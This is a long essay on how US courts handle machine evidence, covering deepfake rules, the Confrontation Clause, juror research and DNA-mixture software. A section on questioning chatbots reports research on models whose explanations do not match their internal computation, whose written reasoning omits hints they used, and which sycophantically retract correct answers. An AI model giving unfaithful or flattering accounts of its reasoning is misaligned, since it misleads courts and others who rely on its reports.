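The Federal Judicial Center's survey, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, asked judges in federal trial and bankruptcy courts whether any party had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Of the judges invited, 931 (45%) responded. Only 15 had encountered such a challenge, and 10 of them had seen just one in 2024 and 2025.

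This is fairly good evidence that deepfake objections were still rare in federal court. It is much weaker evidence about deepfakes, because the survey counted challenges. A false objection to a genuine recording would count, while a fake that nobody suspected would not. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes and produced the rulings in *Mendones* and *Matter of M.S.*

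One judge described a case in which an informant in Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why. Its docket contains no ruling on the evidence, so a researcher who searched for rulings on deepfakes would not have found the case. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

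The judges disagreed about changing the rules. Among those who had never faced a challenge, 55% of those who answered wanted an amendment. Only five of the 15 with experience did. Fifteen judges are too few to support a firm conclusion, but most of them evidently thought they could manage without a new rule. They had not all managed in the same way, however. Eight judges had required some initial showing from the challenger, and nine had not. (Two of these 17 had skipped the question about whether they had faced a challenge.)

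### Whether courts need a new rule

Edward Cheng, a law professor whose essay appears in Capra's memo, thinks existing rules are adequate for deepfakes. People have always been able to forge evidence, and jurors trusted video because faking it well used to take skill and time. If fakes become common, Cheng expects jurors to trust video less and to look instead at who is presenting it. He compares the problem to eyewitness testimony, which jurors also tend to overrate. Courts usually leave that problem to cross-examination and expert evidence.

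The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to many of the convictions that DNA testing later overturned. Capra also replies that deepfakes could fool jurors for years before they adjust their expectations, and that if jurors do come to distrust all video, they will discount genuine recordings along with fake ones.

In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Delfino argues that deepfakes are far more sophisticated than other forgeries and that judges should decide authenticity, because studies are beginning to show that jurors cannot really detect fakes. She said the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand". Capra's draft would give judges part of that role. He expects them to do better than jurors because they will see many disputed recordings, but the survey suggests that very few have had that practice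 yet. For now, their advantage is that they can order a forensic examination or demand the original device before the jury sees anything.

The committee has repeatedly chosen to wait. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee decided in 2025 to keep a draft ready for quick use instead of publishing it for comment. Furman reported the same choice in May 2026, citing the small number of cases and the survey. A ready draft saves drafting time, but comment and approval would still take years. The day after the committee's October meeting, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned about deepfake evidence. Law360 has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rules project.

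Some states have begun their own work on authentication. The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists a marked-up version of the state's authentication rule, based on the federal proposals. The New York court system's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2026) attached a report on evidence and authenticity to its annual report.

A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The lawyer offering a recording, who can ask the client for the original phone, must therefore check it first, whether or not the opponent notices a problem. The law would not stop a client who deceives a careful lawyer, and it does not cover people who represent themselves.

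## What cross-examination can and cannot reveal about a machine

If a judge admits a machine's output, the opponent can still try to reduce its weight by cross-examining the witness who presents it. John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise shaped American evidence law, was thinking of human witnesses when he called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

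Suppose a bystander testifies that she saw the defendant stab someone. A lawyer can test her perception by asking whether she stood across a dark street without her glasses, her memory by asking whether she recognized him only after seeing his picture in the news, and her sincerity by asking whether she has a grudge against him. The lawyer can also ask what she means, since a witness who says she is "pretty sure" may be less certain than the jury assumes.

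### Human faults and their machine counterparts

Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that jurors who rely on a machine's output are trusting a source, much as they trust a witness. They can examine a bloody knife for themselves, but they cannot tell whether a blood-alcohol reading is right by looking at it. She compares the faults that make people unreliable with those that can make a machine's output false or misleading.

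| Fault in a person | Machine counterpart | Roth's example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Someone designs the machine to give false results, or it develops that behavior in training | Volkswagen engineers' software, which misreported emissions during pollution tests |
| Speaking unclearly | The output is vague, or a worn part garbles it | A digital thermometer with a weak battery, whose eights look like sixes |
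| Misperceiving | A coding error, a bad assumption, poor training data or a wrong input spoils the analysis | A program that treats three handshakes in a row as a sign of drug dealing |
| Forgetting | No close counterpart | None |

Machines are rarely designed to deceive, but questioning a witness is a poor way to detect one that is. The technicians who ran the official tests on Volkswagen's cars could have answered every question honestly without knowing that software lowered the cars' emissions during testing. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the fraud by measuring emissions on the road.

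Misunderstandings are probably more common, even among judges. In a New York murder case, the DNA program TrueAllele compared John Wakefield's DNA with a mixture on the cord used to strangle the victim. It gave a likelihood ratio of 5.88 billion, which meant that the DNA data were 5.88 billion times more probable if Wakefield had contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated Black person had. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, wrote instead that it was 5.88 billion times more probable that Wakefield was a contributor.

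With a number that large, the mistake may not matter much. But if the ratio were 100 and any of 10,000 people could equally well have left the DNA, the chance that a particular matching person had left it would be only about 1%. An expert who understands the statistics can explain this under cross-examination, if the lawyer knows to ask.

Some defendants argue that the programmer is the real source of a machine's output and should have to testify. Roth rejects this because a programmer who designs a breath-testing machine has not observed anyone's breath. Programmers also often cannot predict what a complex program will do. She compares a programmer to the professor who trained an expert witness, who influenced the expert's opinion but cannot say whether it is right in a particular case.

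### Questions an analyst can and cannot answer

Suppose an analyst testifies that face-recognition software matched the defendant to a blurred image from a store camera. The most productive questions would be about what she did:

- Did you brighten or crop the image before the search?
- How many searches did you run, and did the defendant appear in all of them?
- Who ranked above him, and why did you rule those people out?
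- Did the detective tell you whom he suspected before you chose a match?
- Has anyone tested this version of the software on images this dark?

Each question could expose a real weakness. If the defendant appeared in only one search out of six, for example, the jury should hear about the other five. But a lawyer who has not seen the search records would have to ask without knowing the answer, which trial lawyers try to avoid because a bad answer can strengthen the other side's case.

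The analyst probably could not answer these:

- Why did the defendant's face score 0.91 and the next man's 0.88?
- Would the scores have changed if the software had learned from different photographs?
- Does the code carry out the method in the vendor's manual?
- What did last month's update change?

If a witness says she doesn't know how a program found a match, the lawyer can point out that nobody in the courtroom can explain it. That may make the jury more cautious, but she would have to give the same answer about a program that was always right. She might also reply that the vendor reports 99% accuracy, which a lawyer without the validation study would have trouble challenging.

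*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic methods such as fingerprint comparison, expects experts to face challenges as a "proxy to the algorithm". *From understanding to justifying*, which considers when people can reasonably trust forensic AI, explains why this could mislead a jury. It argues that people without technical training find the details of testing hard to grasp, so they will rely mostly on the expert's qualifications, the laboratory's accreditation and the method's acceptance among scientists. An analyst's confidence or nervousness could therefore make a program look more or less reliable than it is.

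Roth warns that questioning a person who only repeats a machine's results can create a "veneer of scrutiny". She adds that cross-examination does not seem to have helped in any of the wrongful convictions that involved unsound forensic science. Those cases show that cross-examination can fail to reveal that an expert is wrong about an entire method. They can't show how often it fails, because they exclude defendants whose lawyers exposed the bad science and won an acquittal.

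### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him", which includes the right to question them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court has read the clause to bar prosecutors from using an absent witness's statement, even one a judge considers reliable, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine that witness.

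The rule covers only "testimonial hearsay", which is hearsay whose main purpose is, roughly, to establish facts for a prosecution. A laboratory report written for the police usually qualifies, while a casual remark to a friend does not. Only criminal defendants have this right, so it does not apply in civil cases.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used laboratory certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine, without calling the analysts. The Court held that the defendant had a right to question them. It rejected the argument that neutral scientific tests deserve an exception, because a lawyer could ask which tests the analysts had run, how those tests could go wrong and whether the analysts had the skill to interpret them.

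In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had measured the driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave, and prosecutors called a different analyst in his place. The replacement knew how such tests worked but could not describe this one or say whether the leave was related to misconduct. The Court ruled that his testimony was not an adequate substitute for the original analyst's.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a common way around those rulings. Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs for an Arizona laboratory but left before the trial. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, read her notes and report, told the jury what they contained and gave his own "independent opinion" that the items were drugs. Arizona's courts allowed this, reasoning that Rast's statements only explained the basis of Longoni's opinion. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that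 the statements could support his opinion only if they were true, so prosecutors were using them as hearsay. The Court left the Arizona courts to decide whether Rast's notes and report were testimonial.

State courts soon began overturning convictions. In *State of Maine v. Rochelle Gleason* (Mead, 2025), the court considered a toxicologist's opinion based on other people's tests. *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause* (Ankney, 2025) reports that the court applied *Smith* and threw out Gleason's conviction for supplying a drug that killed someone. Law360 describes a similar 2025 Massachusetts ruling in a case where a supervisor testified after thoroughly reviewing an absent analyst's work.

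*Smith* left courts with a practical problem because several people may work on one sample. Sharp (2026), in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, calls the decision narrow and well reasoned but argues that it has already created new difficulties. It is also not always clear which statements are testimonial. Justice Alito wrote in *Franklin v. New York* (2025) that the Court's decisions on the question continue to "confound courts, attorneys, and commentators".

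A New Mexico case shows how automation can reduce the number of people a defendant may question. Technicians at a private laboratory prepared DNA samples from a sexual assault examination and ran them through machines. Prosecutors planned to call only the analyst who interpreted the data. After *Smith*, the trial judge excluded her because she depended on what the technicians had done. Judge Hanisee (2026), writing for an appeals court in *State v. Gabaldon*, reversed, holding that raw machine data is not testimonial and that the analyst could testify to her own interpretation of it. The defense could still ask whether she knew that the technicians had followed the proper steps, but she had not watched them, so she could not say whether someone had swapped two samples.

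### Why courts say a machine makes no statement

In 2015, a federal appeals court considered whether a digital pin on a Google Earth map was hearsay. Border agents had arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado for re-entering the United States illegally, but he said they had caught him in Mexico. An agent had recorded the location with a GPS device, and when she entered the coordinates into Google Earth, the program put a pin north of the border. The court accepted that the pin made a clear assertion and would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. Because the program had placed it, the court treated it as a matter of authentication instead.

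Writing for North Carolina's Supreme Court in *State v. Lester* (2025), Justice Earls defended this approach more fully. Prosecutors had used Verizon's records to show about 100 calls and texts between the defendant's phone and the phone of a child he was accused of abusing. Earls held that records produced entirely by a computer are neither hearsay nor testimonial. The hearsay rule defines a statement as something a person intends to assert, and a computer has no intentions. It would log the same call whether or not anyone later committed a crime. She also asked what cross-examination could achieve, since a machine has no memory to probe and cannot sit in the witness chair.

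This is convincing for phone logs, because Verizon records calls to run its business and a mistake in the log is unlikely to favor the prosecution. Earls also distinguished the raw output from a person's interpretation of it, which a defendant may still challenge. For example, if a doctor reads a blood-sugar measurement and diagnoses diabetes, the diagnosis is a human statement. She left open whether AI might require a different answer.

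Her reasoning is weaker for software that interprets evidence. She wrote that ambiguity, dishonesty and bias "simply do not apply to machines", but Volkswagen programmed its software to deceive emissions tests, and that dishonesty would matter to a jury. A DNA program also contains choices about which faint signals to count and which population to use for comparison. A human analyst who made those choices in a report for prosecutors would have to answer questions about them.

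Roth compares such software to the sworn statements that English officials once took in private and used at trial in place of live witnesses. The drafters of the Sixth Amendment wanted to end that practice. Although a program has no intention of accusing anyone, the prosecutors who use its output do. Roth also points out that the present rule gives prosecutors an incentive to automate, because each automated step may leave the defendant with one fewer witness to confront.

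Courts have a practical reason to resist this argument. Under *Crawford*, a defendant is normally entitled to cross-examine a witness whose testimonial statement prosecutors use. If a program were a witness, judges might have to exclude all its output, however accurate. Roth would avoid this by reading "confrontation" as a right to test a source in whatever way suits it, including through access to the software or written questions about its settings. Welton (2024), in the *Stanford Law Review*, also disputes that machines cannot be confronted and offers practical guidance for lawyers with little money. But *Crawford* describes the Confrontation Clause as guaranteeing one particular test, cross-examination, so substituting another is awkward.

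In Wakefield's case, the state laboratory found DNA on the victim's shirt collar that about one unrelated person in 1,088 could have contributed. The computer program TrueAllele used fainter data that the laboratory had ignored and gave a ratio of 170 quintillion for the same sample. Wakefield argued, at trial and then before New York's highest court, that the program's source code was the witness against him. The trial judge asked how anyone cross-examines a computer program. Wakefield's lawyer answered that defense experts would read the code and that he would then question Mark Perlin, the program's developer, about their findings.

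DiFiore agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, since Perlin's company had prepared it for the prosecution. But she held that the code was "not an entity that can be cross-examined" and that questioning Perlin was enough. The lawyer had also made a more modest request, to see the code so that he could question Perlin properly. DiFiore ruled that Wakefield had not raised this argument correctly and had never shown the trial judge a specific need for the code. Judge Jenny Rivera thought the trial judge should have excluded the results because no independent expert had examined the code. She still voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming, including Wakefield's admissions to three people that he had choked the victim.

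Perlin was a far better witness than an analyst who had only run the program. He could explain the program's assumptions and the choices the operator had to make, such as the number of people in a mixture. But the defense could not check his answers against the code. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Wakefield's lawyer, Hug (2022), asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Confrontation Clause requires disclosure of such code. The Court has not yet answered that question.

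### Substitutes for questioning the machine

Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that the evidence rules give parties too few ways to challenge information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. Lawyers have some alternatives, but most require money or the other side's cooperation.

The closest equivalent to questioning a machine is running it again with different inputs. A lawyer might ask a human expert, "Would your opinion change if three people had touched the cord?" A defense expert with access to the DNA program could enter three contributors instead of two and see whether the result changed. The expert wouldn't need the source code, and DiFiore noted that a free trial of TrueAllele was available for checking known samples. But the expert would need the version used in the case, and Perlin testified that his team had "made no effort to preserve" earlier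 versions.

A lawyer can also look for contradictions. Courts let parties challenge human witnesses with their earlier inconsistent statements. The rules refer to witnesses as persons, and Roth would change them to allow the same challenge to machines. The defense teams used this method when they compared Cybercheck reports, as did the New York judge who got three answers from Copilot. If two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, but matching answers are much weaker evidence that the machine is right.

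Some mistakes come from the person who entered the data. In criminal cases in England and Wales, a party offering machine output that depends on information supplied by a person must prove that the information was accurate (Criminal Justice Act 2003, section 129). Roth thinks a similar rule might make sense in the United States. Such a rule would catch a mistyped measurement but not a faulty formula.

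Calling the developer as a witness works best for questions about design, such as why the program ignores signals below a certain level. A lawyer can also ask who paid for the work. But developers of machine-learning systems may not know why a given input produced a given result, and requiring one to attend every trial would be expensive. Roth suggests that a programmer could instead testify before a scientific commission, and again whenever the software changed. Defendants would then not each have to pay to raise the same questions about design, but the commission would not discover that an analyst had entered the wrong sample in a particular case.

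An opposing expert can explain faults that the first expert missed or won't admit. In Wakefield's case, though, the defense expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was in the mixtures on the collar and the cord. He argued that it might have got there indirectly, which challenged the meaning of the match rather than the software.

The easiest substitute is a warning from the judge that machines make mistakes. This requires no access to the software, but a general warning may make jurors doubt a good program as much as a bad one. Roth also considers requiring supporting evidence, perhaps a second program's result, for convictions based on certain kinds of machine output, but two programs that used the same flawed data could produce the same wrong answer.

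### Questioning a language model

Unlike most programs, a chatbot can answer questions. Roth foresaw in 2017 that courts might want to question such systems. She thought questioning them could clear up ambiguities, test hypothetical facts and address contradictions, much as it does with human experts.

Suppose a store employee whom a chatbot named as a thief goes on trial, and her lawyer asks the chatbot why it named her. A language model generates its reply from the text and images it receives, so it may have no record of its original answer unless someone supplies the earlier conversation. Even with that record, it generates the explanation afterward, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the answer.

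Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. This explanation did not match the calculations the researchers had traced.

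Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. A saved copy of that reasoning would be better evidence than an explanation produced months later, but it may also leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

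Models can sometimes report on their own workings. In a later experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. It correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time, far too rarely for a court to rely on such reports.

Leading questions, the cross-examiner's usual tool, could push a model to retract a correct answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked models that had answered correctly whether they were sure. One early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Newer models may do this less often, but before relying on a model's admission of error, a lawyer would have to show that the model does not admit error just as readily when it is right.

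The employee's lawyer would learn more from an experiment. An expert could submit the video and photographs a hundred times, changing the order of the photographs or removing the employee's. If the chatbot usually picked whoever came first, or confidently named someone else when her photograph was missing, the jury would have a good reason to ignore its answer.

### How jurors respond

Even a good cross-examination helps only if jurors understand it. Researchers have studied this by giving volunteers a video or written account of a trial, varying one part of it and comparing their verdicts.

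In an early experiment, reported in *Reasoning About Scientific Evidence* (1999), Margaret Bull Kovera and colleagues showed mock jurors a trial about a sexually hostile workplace. An expert described a psychological study, and the researchers varied the study's quality and how well the cross-examination exposed its flaws. Better cross-examination did not noticeably help jurors tell good research from bad.

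In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which the defense expert's research was either sound or flawed. Adding a prosecution expert made jurors more skeptical of expert testimony in general and produced more guilty verdicts, whether or not the second expert had identified a real flaw. If jurors treat disputes about software the same way, an opponent could weaken a sound result by hiring an expert to disagree with it.

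Later experiments found that cross-examination can work when it explains a specific fault. Austin and Kovera (2015) reported that it helped mock jurors recognize when a study lacked a control group. *Individual versus group decision making* describes a mock trial with one strong expert and one weak one. Mock jurors were more likely to side with the strong expert when cross-examination exposed flaws in the weak expert's research as well as covering matters such as credentials. Part of the benefit came from more productive deliberation. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have missed this effect because their participants never deliberated.

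The results most relevant to machine evidence concern error rates. In *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Evidence* (2020), William Crozier, Jeff Kukucka and Brandon Garrett gave 1,398 American adults a transcript in which a forensic examiner supplied the main evidence. Some participants learned how the examiner had done on blind tests, in which examiners do not know that a sample is a test. Participants who learned of a poor record convicted less often than those given no information, but those who learned of a good record did not convict more often. In a second study of 1,420 people, cross-examination further reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record.

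Jurors who heard nothing about the examiner's test results apparently assumed they were good. They may assume the same about software, which would make an undisclosed error rate especially damaging. The second study also suggests that a lawyer does better with a specific number than with a general reminder that machines make mistakes.

Jurors' reactions to error rates also depend on how much they already trust the forensic method. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) asked 897 people to judge a case that rested on either fingerprint or voice comparison. Information about errors cut the odds of a guilty vote by about two-thirds for fingerprints, which people tend to trust. It had no clear effect for voice comparison, which they already doubted.

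It is hard to say whether jurors trust AI too much or too little. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (2025) reviews conflicting findings. In one experiment, 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions in important legal matters as more useful than those of human experts. In another, participants considered a human judge fairer than a robot in three kinds of hearing. These studies asked about AI as a decision-maker, so they are only indirect evidence of how a jury would treat a face match or a DNA result.

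*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested a task closer to a juror's. Participants read witness statements about a homicide, a trespass and a case of threats, and estimated how likely each defendant was to be guilty. They also received advice from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own opinions. At trial, jurors normally hear the machine's result before they hear it challenged.

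## DNA-mixture software as a test of the whole process

Defendants in the United States have been challenging probabilistic genotyping software for more than a decade. These programs estimate how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a particular person. They include TrueAllele, which prosecutors used against John Wakefield, and STRmix, from a government institute in New Zealand. By November 2024, 89 American laboratory systems were using STRmix, according to a prosecution brief by the State of New Jersey (2025). Defense lawyers have demanded the programs' code, asked judges to exclude their results and cross-examined their developers, leaving a long record of the errors each step can catch.

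### Why complex mixtures need software

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at about twenty standard locations where people tend to differ. At each location, a person inherits one version, or allele, from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and an instrument draws a chart with a peak for each allele it detects. One person's DNA should produce no more than two peaks at a location, so three or more suggest a mixture.

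The analyst must then work out which alleles came from the same person. Four peaks could come from two people with two alleles each, or from three people who share some alleles. If someone left only a few cells, copying may miss one of their alleles. Copying also creates small false peaks, called stutter, that can look like a minor contributor's DNA.

Human analysts handle two-person mixtures fairly well but struggle with more complex ones. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that laboratories have reached widely different results from the same mixtures. *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), a federal appeals decision on STRmix, cites studies suggesting that knowing about the other evidence often biases analysts' interpretation of a mixture against the suspect.

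### How the software calculates a likelihood ratio

A program does not have to decide whether each peak is real. It considers many combinations of DNA types that the contributors might have, and estimates how probable the observed peaks would be under each. It reports the result as a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(*E* | *H*₁, *I*) / Pr(*E* | *H*₂, *I*)

*E* is the pattern of peaks. *H*₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and *H*₂ is usually that an unknown, unrelated person did. *I* stands for the assumptions, such as the number of contributors. The top line is the probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed, and the bottom line is their probability if the unknown person did.

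Suppose a victim's DNA explains most of the peaks at one location, and only two DNA types could explain the rest.

| Other contributor's type | Chance of producing these peaks | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| A (the suspect's type) | 60% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 10% |

If the suspect contributed, the probability of these peaks is 0.6. If an unknown person contributed instead, it is (0.6 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.10), or 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. Programs multiply the ratios from separate locations, so ten locations like this one would give 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion.

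Multiplication also magnifies small disagreements between programs. If a second program put type B's chance of producing the peaks at 50% instead of 20%, its ratio at each location would be 7.5. Over ten locations, the combined ratio would be about 563 million, roughly 1/110 of the first program's result.

The choice of *H*₂ can matter even more. A full brother has the same type as the suspect at a given location at least a quarter of the time. So if *H*₂ were that the suspect's brother left the DNA, the ratio could not exceed 4 at each location, or about one million across ten locations.

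People often take a ratio of one million to mean that the suspect has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. This is called the prosecutor's fallacy, and Chief Judge DiFiore made a similar mistake about the ratio in Wakefield's case. To work out how likely the suspect is to have left the DNA, a juror also needs the odds based on everything else in the case:

odds after the DNA evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

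Suppose nothing else connects the suspect to the sample, and each of five million other people is as likely as he is to have left the DNA. With a likelihood ratio of one million, the odds that he left it are 1 to 5 million before the test and 1 to 5 after it, a probability of about 17%. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to him and nine others, the same ratio would make the odds more than 100,000 to 1 that he left it. Even then, he might be innocent, because DNA can reach an object through a handshake or a shared towel.

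### When two programs disagree

In October 2011, someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. The main DNA evidence was a mixture from under the boy's fingernails, and the state police laboratory could not say whether Hillary had contributed to it. TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, according to the trial judge's ruling on the evidence, *The People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary* (Catena, 2016). Prosecutors charged Hillary anyway and had the data sent to John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers. He reported a likelihood ratio of 526,000 in favor of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000, according to STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*.

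The programs had used different data. Buckleton counted only peaks above the state laboratory's threshold for telling real peaks from background noise. Eleven alleles above that threshold matched Hillary's, and none was unexplained. TrueAllele also uses fainter peaks. Its maker, Cybergenetics, argued in *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) that using all the data showed Hillary "wasn't there". That claim is stronger than an inconclusive result supports, and the company had a commercial interest in discrediting its rival.

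Buckleton had also chosen some settings himself, because the state laboratory had never tested STRmix on its own samples. For example, he set the rate at which stray alleles appear in a sample to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. At a hearing, he called his approach the "next best practice". Catena found that scientists generally accepted STRmix but excluded its result because the laboratory had not validated the software. The hearing kept out a doubtful number, but Catena did not have to decide which program was right. He later acquitted Hillary.

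*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examined a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele both supported the conclusion that the defendant had not contributed DNA to the sample. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favor of that conclusion. TrueAllele's ratio was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the comparison population. On the Justice Department's verbal scale, a ratio of 24 is "limited support" and anything above one million is "very strong support".

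Thompson compared the results location by location and traced the gap to the programs' thresholds, settings and estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, and to an ad hoc method that TrueAllele used at some locations. Both programs' developers replied that the input data explained much of the gap. Cybergenetics pointed out that STRmix had ignored peaks that TrueAllele used, and found that STRmix gave stronger evidence that the defendant was not a contributor when it received more of those peaks. *Comments arising from WJ Thompson* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, including Buckleton, 2023) agreed that more similar inputs bring the outputs closer together.

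These replies are a good rebuttal to the claim that one program simply miscalculated, but they also support Thompson's broader point that the result depends on debatable choices. A jury that hears a single number will not know how much it depends on someone's choice of threshold.

Butler and colleagues describe a larger test, published in 2024, that made 152 comparisons between the two programs on laboratory-made mixtures. The programs' ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of comparisons and differed by a factor of at least 10,000 in 26%. Many of the large gaps would not have changed an analyst's conclusion, but 14 comparisons (9%) had differences that the researchers considered informative. For one four-person mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of more than a million in favor of a person having contributed, while TrueAllele gave a ratio of more than ten million against.

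Analysts also add variation. In proficiency tests that Butler and colleagues reviewed, participants assumed that one four-person mixture had three, four or five contributors. Their ratios ranged from about 100 to 10²⁸, and seven results wrongly excluded someone who had contributed.

### Who found the faults

New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and used it in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017, according to Abebe and colleagues. A Brooklyn judge excluded its results in *People v. Collins* (2015) because DNA experts had not generally accepted the program, but the ruling was not based on a fault in the code.

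The following year, in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defense. The defense's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a step that the laboratory had not disclosed. The program left out any location where the detected alleles together made up at least 97% of those in the population. The laboratory had added this step after its original validation study, so the study could not have measured its effect.

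Leaving out a location has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. If the location's ratio would be 0.5, which favors the defendant, omitting it doubles the overall ratio against him. Omitting a location with a ratio above 1 would help him instead. The laboratory maintained that the program was sound.

The judge made the code public in October 2017, after the news organization ProPublica asked her to. By then the city was switching to STRmix, which its laboratory still uses, according to the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Standard Operating Instructions* (2026). But results from the old program remained in use. A federal appeals court upheld the use of the abandoned program in 2020, as Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method* reports. A year later, Sutton cited that decision to support the view that such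 software is generally accepted.

Litigants did not find the best-known errors in STRmix. In March 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding fault had affected likelihood ratios in 60 criminal cases. The laboratory and the developers found the fault, and the laboratory issued corrected figures. Researchers also found an error in EuroForMix, another program, when they compared its results with STRmix's. Butler and colleagues report that the error was in how EuroForMix modeled stutter.

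Developers and laboratories can find accidental errors more easily than a defense team because they can run thousands of samples and notice odd results, while a defense team usually has one sample and limited time before trial. But in New York, the laboratory had deliberately added the step that Adams found, so further testing by its own staff would not have led to disclosure. Disclosure required an opponent with a court order and an expert who could read the code.

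### Validation and the *Gissantaner* decision

In September 2016, President Obama's science advisers called DNA-mixture programs a major improvement on human judgment, but found that published studies supported them only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person in question had supplied at least 20% of the DNA. They wanted people other than the developers to test the programs on a wider range of samples.

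STRmix's developers responded by compiling validation results from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that the program performed consistently across different equipment and mixture ratios. The validation study covered a wide range of conditions but was not fully independent, because the developers had helped to write it.

A case in Michigan fell well outside the advisers' limits. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. STRmix divided the DNA on the pistol among three people and estimated that one had supplied 7% of it, or eight or nine cells. It calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favor of Gissantaner being that person.

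Judge Janet Neff held a hearing, appointed two experts and excluded the result. She was concerned that the state police laboratory had not properly validated STRmix for a mixture this complex, according to Duke Law (2020). One of her experts turned out to be president of the firm that employed the defense's expert, which suggests that neutral specialists can be hard to find in a small field.

Sutton's court reversed her in 2021. He wrote that under *Daubert*, judges should ask whether a method can be tested, and that complaints about how well someone tested it generally belong in cross-examination. He also held that peer review did not require independent authors. The laboratory had tested mixtures with smaller contributions, but it had not supplied the likelihood ratios or false-positive rates from those tests. Sutton thought the defense could point out any missing figures at trial.

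His reading of testability excludes very little, because almost any program can be tested. The evidence on error rates was more persuasive. In one study, STRmix wrongly favored inclusion for about 1% of 300,000 people who had not contributed to a mixture, mostly with low ratios. A high ratio is therefore unlikely to come from a non-contributor. But the study was too small to check a ratio of 49 million directly, because if such a ratio is accurate, at most one non-contributor in 49 million should score that high.

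### The NIST review

NIST published a draft of its review in 2021 and the final version in December 2024. Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures. They also say that a laboratory needs validation data from samples as complex as the one in the case, and that too little data is public for outsiders to judge how reliable the programs are.

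Several laboratories replied that accreditation inspectors had already reviewed their studies, and invited the NIST team to examine the data privately. The team declined because the public would then just have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022), which Buckleton also co-wrote, responded to the draft's count of mistakes in proficiency tests.

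The final review also says that there is "no single, true likelihood ratio" for a sample, because each ratio depends on a model and its assumptions. An opponent therefore cannot show that 49 million is wrong by comparing it with the true ratio. Researchers can still test whether a program gives high ratios to contributors and low ratios to everyone else.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Courts have continued to admit results from this software in most recent challenges. In March 2025, the court in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* refused to exclude STRmix results after a hearing (Lemieux, 2025).

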